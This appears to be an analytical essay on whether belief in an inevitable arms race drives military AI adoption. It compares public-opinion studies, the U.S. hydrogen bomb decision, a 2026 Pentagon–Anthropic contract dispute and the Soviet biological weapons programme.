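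Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. They expected people who thought AI risky to support its military use less, but these people supported it more. They suggest that some people treat the risks as a reason to have the technology, as the theory of a self-fulfilling race would predict. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. But these are correlations, and the survey gave respondents no new information about rivals. People who believe AI is powerful might well think it both risky and worth having.

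Accuracy also affects public support for autonomous weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of the weapon misidentifying its targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The risk affected support in all four countries, but the type of enemy had no significant effect. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an earlier experiment with 999 Americans, found that support for an autonomous drone rose quickly once people learned that it was even slightly less likely than a remote-controlled one to hit the wrong target. Neither experiment tested what happens when the enemy has autonomous weapons of its own, so they don't contradict Gallup. They do suggest that an army could win people over with a more accurate weapon without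 mentioning China.

### From public opinion to official decisions

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose 2013 survey found majority opposition to autonomous weapons, objected to Horowitz's method in the Duck of Minerva article, arguing that leading questions can produce almost any answer. His scenarios, she wrote, gave people reasons to favour the weapons but none to fear them, such as civilian deaths or robots that go haywire. Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, only to test how context changes opinions, and that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. Carpenter's objection is sound if the aim is to learn what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them. But a claim that rivals are bound to adopt AI is itself an attempt to persuade, so judging its effects requires measuring the shift in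 opinion that she distrusts.

The polls found shifts in opinion among the public, which does not decide which weapons an army fields. Horowitz points out that most people know little about foreign policy and form their views partly from what politicians and other prominent people tell them. If so, the polls mainly show how officials could win consent for decisions they have already made. Winning consent can still affect adoption, since a government that expects protests may hold back, but less than changing the officials' own minds would.

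Studies of soldiers are a little more relevant. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members questioned the merits of working with AI even in an imagined war against a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on the machines' technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Senior officials may react differently. They see secret intelligence about rivals, which should make them less dependent on public forecasts, but they would also be blamed if a rival surprised them.

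### Belief in a technical trend

Beliefs can bring about adoption even if no rival does anything. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, which grew steadily more accurate during the Cold War. *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) describes the book as an account of how shared visions of technology won support for developing such weapons and influenced policy. MacKenzie argued that missiles kept getting more accurate partly because people believed they would. Engineers who expected better guidance worked on it, officials who expected it funded it, and organisations grew up with an interest in continuing the work. Airlines wanted cheaper, more reliable navigation systems, and theirs improved in those ways instead.

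The same thing can happen to military AI if officials expect software to take over a function and so give the software their money, data and best officers. The software improves, the older method stagnates, and after ten years the software is better. It would be hard to tell this from a case in which the software would have become better anyway. But MacKenzie's argument fits AI less well than missile guidance, where the armed forces were the main customers. Private companies pay for most AI research, so the models would keep improving even if the Pentagon lost interest. The Pentagon's beliefs matter more for functions with no civilian equivalent, such as judging a missile warning.

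### Companies that sell the race

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while two of its contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, were pressing it to spend more to counter China.

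The increase in spending does not show that the lobbying worked, because AI improved enormously in those years and defence ministries would probably have wanted more of it anyway. There is stronger evidence of what companies wanted than of what they achieved. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's later advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

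*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström's sequel to their first model, shows how an interested outsider could cause a conflict just by talking. It adds a "provocateur" who wants the first country to be aggressive, knows how reluctant its leader is, and can send a public message. The provocateur speaks up when the leader is wavering. The second country expects the message to make the first more aggressive, so it becomes more aggressive itself, and the wavering leader follows out of fear. Silence does damage too, because the second country infers from it that the leader was not wavering and may have been hawkish from the start. Both countries would be better off without the provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström had in mind figures such as Ariel Sharon, whose visit to the Temple Mount in 2000 helped to set off the second Palestinian uprising. An arms company fits the model only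 partly, since the provocateur would like the other country to stay peaceful and a company may do better if it doesn't.

### A race in name

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that an actual race and the story that there is one could each encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to Transformer.

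In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race, mainly because military spending on AI is too small. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which a rivalry is an arms race only if military spending grows abnormally fast on both sides. Normal growth was 4 to 5% a year, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10% and could reach 25%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre also thinks the word "arms" is wrong because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon.

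His spending test is reasonable for deciding what to call the rivalry, but it is a poor measure of how much the rivalry drives adoption. The Pentagon's AI request grew by about 31% a year between 2021 and 2024 and was still too small to affect overall budget growth. Software is also cheap to distribute. An army can give a chatbot to two million people for much less than the cost of a fleet, so intense competition to adopt AI might barely affect its spending.

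Scharre thinks the rivalry is better described as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. He recalls that Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Both sides suffered from gas, and neither gained much from it. He thinks armed forces might hand control to machines mainly because of competitive pressure to act faster. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if rivals let machines make decisions faster but badly. Matching those rivals could leave everyone worse off, much as both states ended with 2 instead of 4.

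Scharre argues that belief in a race does harm more directly when armed forces skip tests to field a system before their rivals do. His main example of what skipped tests can cause is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure from a funding deadline, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. Because the pressure didn't come from a foreign rival, the case shows that haste can kill but not that belief in a race causes haste. Scharre wants the United States to test its military AI properly, tell other states that it is doing so, and avoid claims of an "AI arms race" that might encourage them to take shortcuts. He doesn't conclude that it should stop adopting the technology.

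## The argument that competition makes adoption inevitable anyway

Someone can accept everything critics say about the race story and still think it makes little difference. On this view competition would spread military AI even if nobody had ever called it inevitable:

1. The technology gives a real advantage to the armed forces that use it.
2. Because of that advantage, some state will adopt it.
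3. States that abstain will lose to the adopters or have to copy them.
4. So the technology spreads, whatever anyone believes.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed the theory behind this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the idea that technology follows its own path and shapes societies more than they shape it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's views, but Dafoe thinks the idea is partly right, depending on the scale of analysis. Historians who study one laboratory or one contract usually find people arguing over real alternatives. Across many states and a century or more, much of that variety disappears because economic and military competition penalises societies that chose badly. Dafoe calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism.

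If ten kingdoms choose their weapons for reasons such as religion, cost and the king's taste, one may happen to choose muskets. A century later, either the other nine will have muskets too or the first kingdom will rule them, even if no king predicted this.

Competition forces states to adopt a weapon only when they have dangerous rivals, the weapon gives a large advantage and there is enough time. Japan's shoguns restricted gun-making for more than two centuries, while they faced no serious foreign enemy. American warships arrived in 1853, and twenty years later Japan had a conscript army and was buying Western rifles.

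But competition can spread weapons through conquest or copying, and only copying depends on the adopter's beliefs. A conqueror can impose his weapons on people who never thought about them. A government that copies a rival's weapon to avoid losing a war is acting on a forecast that may be wrong. Conquerors have wiped out very few states since 1945, so weapons now spread almost entirely by copying. Competition therefore works largely through the fear of losing, which critics say inevitability claims increase. Defenders can reply that real wars correct mistaken fears, as when armies elsewhere bought drones after watching them work in Ukraine. That is a good reply for drones, but a weaker one for weapons that nobody has yet used against a capable enemy.

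### How large the advantage is

Jon Lindsay doubts that AI which succeeds in business will do as well in battle. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), he describes today's AI as a cheap source of prediction, meaning that it fills in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the contents of a photograph. Cheap prediction makes good data more valuable, along with judgement, which means deciding what matters. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether you should take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

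Companies have profited from AI where they have plenty of data and agree on what they want. War is rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and the enemy tries to make the next example different. People on the same side also disagree about what they are fighting for and whom they may attack. Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified in 2017 as favourable to machine learning, including clear goals, large sets of examples and a problem that does not change quickly. He thinks armies easily meet only one, a tolerance for error, and not even that in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. If AI speeds up war, as enthusiasts expect, the problem will change faster and the systems will become outdated sooner.

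His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against Soviet missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels and published his reasons in 1985. The software would have had to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against missiles and decoys that the Soviets could alter on the day of the attack. Ordinary military software becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and the Navy used to fly programmers to its ships by helicopter to do this. Nobody could have made such repairs during a nuclear attack. Some people told Parnas that the software could not be built but that the project should continue because it might fund good research. Armed forces can spend heavily on a technology without believing it will give them an advantage, so its spread does not prove that it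 works.

Part of this is now out of date. Lindsay joked that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be, but three years later American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. Two of the eight conditions also fit the AI of 2017 better than current models. They are that a task should not need long chains of reasoning or an explanation of the answer.

His narrower forecast has done better. He expected military AI to be most useful in the parts of war that resemble office work, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. GenAI.mil is mostly office software, and Maven mainly sifts images for intelligence analysis, for which armies have enormous amounts of data. The advantage is therefore real for some functions and unproven for others. A system for judging whether a nuclear missile attack has begun would have no data from real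 attacks, because there has never been one.

### Whether someone will adopt, and who has to follow

The more states are able to adopt a weapon, the more likely it is that at least one will. If each of nine states had an independent 10% chance of adopting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. With thirty states, it is about 96%. AI is cheap to copy and has a huge civilian market, so many states could field it, whereas in 1949 only two could have considered building a hydrogen bomb.

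This arithmetic assumes that each state decides independently. If states hold back because others do, restraint by all of them is much more likely than the arithmetic suggests. It also matters which state adopts. The United States might feel bound to match a Chinese system but ignore the same one in a small, distant country.

Some battles fully support the claim that armies lose if they don't adopt new weapons. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern rifles killed about 10,000 men and lost fewer than 50. Lindsay calls such one-sided contests outliers and says armies have strong incentives not to repeat them. That helps the case for inevitability, since most armies may avoid such defeats by copying their rivals in time.

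States that gave up nuclear weapons, or stopped trying to build them, have fared less badly than the argument implies. Sweden worked towards a bomb after 1945 but stopped in the 1960s. It stayed outside any alliance for the rest of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union did not attack it. Ukraine is the usual counterexample. It agreed in 1994 to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, which seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Many Ukrainians regret the agreement. But Russia had kept control of the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to turn the warheads into a deterrent of its own.

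Japan, West Germany and South Korea could forgo nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them with its own. This reduced their independence but did not lead to defeat in a war. However, their restraint depended on another state having the weapons. The strongest states, such as the United States and China, have no more powerful ally that could make up for military AI they chose not to adopt.

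A state can also respond to a rival's weapon without copying it. Lindsay expects people who face automated armies to avoid battle, feed the software false data, or move the fighting to places it wasn't trained for. Some of these responses are worse for civilians than copying would be.

### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949 the United States had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, a weapon of enormous power, while facing a hostile Soviet Union and with no stronger ally to protect it. If competition ever leaves a state without a choice, it should have done so in this case.

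The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American physicists, Edward Teller above all, urged the government to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times more powerful than the existing bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue it. On 30 October the eight members present unanimously advised against an all-out effort, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

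Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the country should never build the weapon and that its example might help limit war. If the Soviets built one anyway, they argued, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. In a separate note, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. Even without inspectors, they thought, the United States would probably detect a rival's test.

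The six recommended restraint whatever the Soviets did. Fermi and Rabi's pledge makes the most sense in an assurance game, because it gives each side a reason to expect the other to hold back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought it would be "intolerable" if the Soviets had the bomb and the United States did not.

President Truman met his three chief advisers on the hydrogen bomb for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to a later account by Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. They said yes, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice. He asked whether the Russians *could* build the bomb, not whether they would. If being without it really was intolerable, the adoption threshold was so low that the mere possibility of a Soviet bomb was enough, and nobody needed to persuade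 him that one was inevitable.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, agreed with him about the Soviets. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have gone ahead regardless. Stalin and his police chief Lavrenty Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it. Sakharov had worked on the programme, but he was a junior physicist in 1950, and he was writing decades later about the thinking of men he had rarely met.

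Documents that Russia released in the 1990s support him on the main point. German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist, drew on them in *American and Soviet H-Bomb Development Programmes* (1996). Soviet physicists were studying the hydrogen bomb by 1946. A decree of June 1948 expanded the work and brought in the group that Sakharov joined, and by the end of that year he had proposed the layered design that the Soviets tested in August 1953. A decree of 26 February 1950 ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The announcement may have sped up the programme, but the programme already existed.

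The 1948 decree came after the spy Klaus Fuchs had sent Moscow information on American studies of the weapon, which the Americans had not yet decided to build. Soviet leaders were therefore reacting to American research, much as Truman later reacted to the Soviet ability to build the weapon. Each government treated what the other might do as a reason to proceed.

Two former insiders have argued that the United States could have waited anyway. One was Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, in *The Advisors* (1976). He estimated that even if the Soviets had kept to their actual timetable and the Americans had begun a full effort only after the Soviet test of August 1953, the Americans would still have had a bomb of several megatons at about the same time as the Soviets, who first tested one in November 1955. In the meantime they would have had thousands of ordinary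 atomic weapons, and in 1952 they tested one with a yield of 500 kilotons, more than thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. York concluded that waiting would have done much less harm than the Joint Chiefs supposed. His argument is persuasive about what happened, but he knew the Soviet dates when he made it. Truman had to decide without them, just after being surprised by a Soviet atomic bomb that most of his advisers had expected years later.

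McGeorge Bundy's *Danger and Survival* (1988) concentrates on 1952, when Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, was secretary to a group of State Department consultants led by Oppenheimer. The group discussed postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test and proposing that neither side test such a weapon. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, pressed the idea. Each side could have detected the other's tests from a distance, because a large test scatters radioactive debris around the world, and the Americans could have kept their device ready in case the Soviets cheated. The government went ahead on 1 November with a test that yielded about 10 megatons. Stalin died four months later. Bundy could not show that Stalin or his successors would have accepted, and rested his case on how little the United States stood to lose by making the offer.

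The counterfactual test has different results for the two Soviet bomb designs. If American officials had expected Soviet restraint in January 1950 and held back, the Soviets would almost certainly still have tested their layered bomb, perhaps a little later, so the American belief mostly reflected what would have happened anyway. The case of the far more powerful two-stage bomb is much less certain. Soviet physicists worked out that design in early 1954, when they knew from American tests that explosions of many megatons were possible, and historians still disagree about how much that knowledge helped them. A ban on testing might have delayed such weapons by years or collapsed within months. Nobody offered one, so we can't learn from the archives which would have happened. This fits Dafoe's point about scale, since competition made some kind of hydrogen bomb very likely but left open how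 soon it came and how large it was.

### If one supplier refuses

Engineers and companies make a similar argument when they say that if they refuse, another supplier will step in. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, tested this claim.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The company could not enforce these limits technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, in which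 he declared a race, then required a similar clause in every AI contract.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

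Hegseth made the replacement claim himself when they met on 24 February, saying he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would blacklist it or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. He would hardly have needed to compel Anthropic if the others could have replaced it at once.

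Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. Congress had created that label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Officials argued that a private company must not constrain lawful military operations, and that they could no longer trust Anthropic not to tamper with its models.

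The Pentagon already had other suppliers when it broke with Anthropic, having hired Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI alongside it in July 2025 (Albon (2025), *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). OpenAI announced a new deal within hours of the break, and generals and investors began calling smaller defence AI companies (Stone (2026), *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that all the work on Maven had moved months before. He said Maven's users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October, about a month after its own deadline, the Pentagon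 had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

So the replacement claim was correct for the work Claude had been doing. The refusal disrupted the Pentagon for some months, and Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

The evidence is much thinner for the two uses that Anthropic refused. The new suppliers took over work that Claude had already been doing within Anthropic's limits, and it is not publicly known how far their models now serve either of the refused purposes. A contract that permits the Pentagon to let a model choose whom to kill does not make the model reliable enough to do so. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands. If Amodei was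 right to doubt Claude's reliability, the same doubt probably applies to its replacements.

The claim also came true partly because of how people acted. There were only four large suppliers, so "another will step in" was a forecast about three companies, each of which could have insisted on the same two limits. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but in a personal capacity. A company that expects its competitors to accept has little commercial reason to refuse, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The government made a second refusal less likely by blacklisting the company that did refuse.

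Two courts have reached different conclusions about the blacklisting. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), which is close to Amodei's own reason for keeping it out of autonomous weapons.

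On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to take Claude back, because the California ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers.

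## Biological weapons, renounced by one side and kept in secret by the other

Nearly twenty years after President Truman concluded that a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb left him no choice, President Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would never use them and would destroy its stockpile. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to expand its own biological weapons programme, which became the largest any country has had.

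### The American decision

The United States had been making biological weapons since the Second World War. Its scientists exposed vaccinated volunteers in Utah to clouds of Q fever, a disabling illness, and dropped light bulbs filled with simulated germs in the New York subway. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes these trials in its introduction to the declassified papers. The stockpile was small, and an inventory of July 1970 lists 220 pounds of anthrax.

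The programme became a political problem during the Vietnam War, when American use of tear gas and herbicides drew protests that soon extended to germ weapons. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, expected the criticism to grow and asked for a review. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one on 28 May. The president's science advisers recommended giving up the weapons entirely. Laird wanted to keep only defensive research, partly so that a rival's discovery could not surprise the country. The State Department's staff recommended backing him.

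The officials doubted the weapons were much use. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, wind and sunlight can spoil an attack, and an epidemic might spread to the attacker's own side. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire.

Nixon may also have renounced germ weapons because they were effective. Secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale, and Jonathan Tucker, who studied the decision in detail in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), thought it plausible that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. By renouncing them, Nixon could suggest to other governments that they weren't worth having, a message Tucker called misleading in *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology.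 Nixon also wanted the credit. The day after the renunciation, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

None of these reasons depended on Soviet restraint. The first annual review of the new policy, in February 1971, admitted that American intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes was inadequate, so Nixon had acted without knowing what his rivals were doing. In the terms of the earlier payoff table, the United States would have gained nothing by keeping the weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own (P was no greater than S), so no forecast about the Soviets could have made keeping them worthwhile.

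Nixon's announcement did not cover toxins, which are poisons that living things make. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making more toxin weapons. But the United States could not yet produce toxins by chemical means alone, so making more would have required the kind of plant Nixon had just promised to give up. In February 1970 he renounced toxin weapons too, however they were made. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, credits Meselson's advice for the decision, though members of Congress had also complained about the omission.

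### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The exception for peaceful and protective purposes allows a laboratory, for example, to keep some anthrax to test a vaccine against it. The Convention does not ban research, and it does not explicitly ban use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited.

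The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. Accounts differ on whether the British draft of the treaty provided for on-site verification. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that the American and Soviet negotiators removed it. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in their 2009 study of Nixon's decision, say that the draft never included it.

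Inspection would have been difficult in any case. The tanks used to grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow bacteria for weapons, so inspectors would have had to judge what a factory was for. The Soviet Union had also long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. The Americans had already given up the weapons, so for them a treaty that others might break was still better than none. They could accept it without trusting the Soviet Union, but the lack of inspections made cheating easy.

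### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet programme dated from 1928. By the late 1960s it was stagnant, and some military leaders thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the leadership decided between 1969 and 1971 to rebuild the programme around genetic engineering. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and biotechnology business but reported to the General Staff.

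The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research and production sites and employed tens of thousands of people. Scientists bred anthrax that resisted several antibiotics and altered plague bacteria so that standard tests would miss them until the patient was very ill. Leitenberg reports that at least seven or eight plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. But the Soviet Union had no practical means of delivering any of it to the continental United States.

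In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over part of the city and six villages. At least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States doubted this and raised the matter with Moscow in 1980, but it could not demand to see the site. Meselson at first found the meat story plausible, but he went to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 his team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

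Western governments learned the programme's size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but it argued about the terms for several years until the effort lapsed.

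### What Soviet leaders believed

Soviet leaders had good reason to fear American germ weapons before 1969. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff traced a top-secret decree of August 1967 that ordered Soviet preparations in response to a large American programme of chemical and biological weapons. The fear was out of date after November 1969, but the Americans helped to sustain it.

Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. In December 1969, a month after Nixon's announcement, his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to publicise the planned destruction of the stockpile so that the world would go on believing in the new policy. Yet after the announcement the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme.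 The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff's article on American deception of the Soviets, has a subheading that raises the question of whether it had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a 900-page history of the Soviet programme in 2012, call this campaign "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

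Other American behaviour looked suspicious from Moscow. In 1970 a US Army journal printed an article about weapons that would harm only certain races. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant official approval, so Soviet officers probably read it that way. The Soviet health minister visited the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that his tour was superficial. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept 100 grams of anthrax, along with other germs and toxins, in defiance of Nixon's order.

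After attending a talk by Leitenberg in 2012, the historian Alex Wellerstein gave a simpler explanation in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). He writes that Soviet officials were sure the Americans were cheating "because it's what they'd do".

Former Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that everyone in the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the United States was developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some scientists thought this was crude propaganda. But Soviet officials apparently increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so, according to a news article about the book, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that the false stories "may have led" to the programme's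 massive expansion in anthrax.

Zilinskas thinks senior Soviet intelligence officers must have had evidence that the American programme had ended but may not have passed it on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals win money for weapons. If Zilinskas is right, some of those who cited the American threat used it as a pretext, while the scientists and planners they briefed sincerely believed in it.

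Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, also wanted the programme because it could bring money to Soviet biology. The field was far behind the West's after the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Soviet leaders to suppress genetics for decades. Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that nobody in the party's Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure that the quotation is genuine, but most of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought that Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win the programme its funding. Americans who mention China to help a funding request succeed are using a similar tactic.

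### Whether the prophecy fulfilled itself

We can compare this case with those of other weapons by asking who said at the time that states would inevitably use or spread the weapons, whether that belief changed what states did, what happened, and what else could explain the outcome.

Prominent Americans warned that germ weapons would spread, but the best-known warnings were conditional, like Kennedy's on nuclear weapons. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg told disarmament negotiators in August 1970 that the new biology could produce far worse weapons, hoping to persuade them to agree on a ban. Meselson (2002), in *Bioterror*, observed that people had turned almost every major technology to hostile use and asked whether the same had to happen to biotechnology. The nearest thing to an inevitability claim came from the KGB, whose briefers told Soviet scientists that the United States was already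 building the weapons.

Fear that biological weapons would spread gave American officials one more reason to give them up, whereas the belief that the Americans were cheating gave Soviet officials a reason to build more, or at least an argument for it that their colleagues would find hard to dispute.

Soviet beliefs about the United States thus helped to drive the Soviet Union to build weapons that the United States had given up. But those beliefs weren't self-fulfilling in the strict sense, because the United States did not resume making biological weapons in response. It did spend more on biological defence in the 1980s, after Sverdlovsk. The Soviet programme was too secret to provoke a full response until it was nearly over, and Nixon's reasons for giving up the weapons still applied.

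Some other states pursued biological weapons after 1972. Iraq, which had signed the Convention but not yet ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991. No state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan did so in China during the Second World War.

American restraint can easily be explained with little reference to beliefs about inevitability. The United States gave up biological weapons, which it thought it could do without, and kept nuclear weapons, which could do far more damage. The case is therefore weak evidence that states can give up a weapon their commanders badly want, such as AI that speeds up targeting. It does show that a great power can hold back while its main rival does not, and suffer no defeat as a result. But the Americans did run a risk, because NATO countries would have been poorly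 prepared if the Soviet Union had used a germ that Western doctors could neither recognise nor treat.

The Soviet programme would probably have existed even if Moscow had believed Nixon. It began in 1928, when the Soviet Union had no American programme to fear. Soviet officers wanted almost any new technology that the West had, and biologists wanted funding. Several of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the main target was China, whose army was clashing with Soviet troops on the border in 1969. Fear of the Americans also doesn't explain the secrecy well, since a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Moscow's mistaken distrust of Nixon probably made the programme larger, and perhaps easier to approve.

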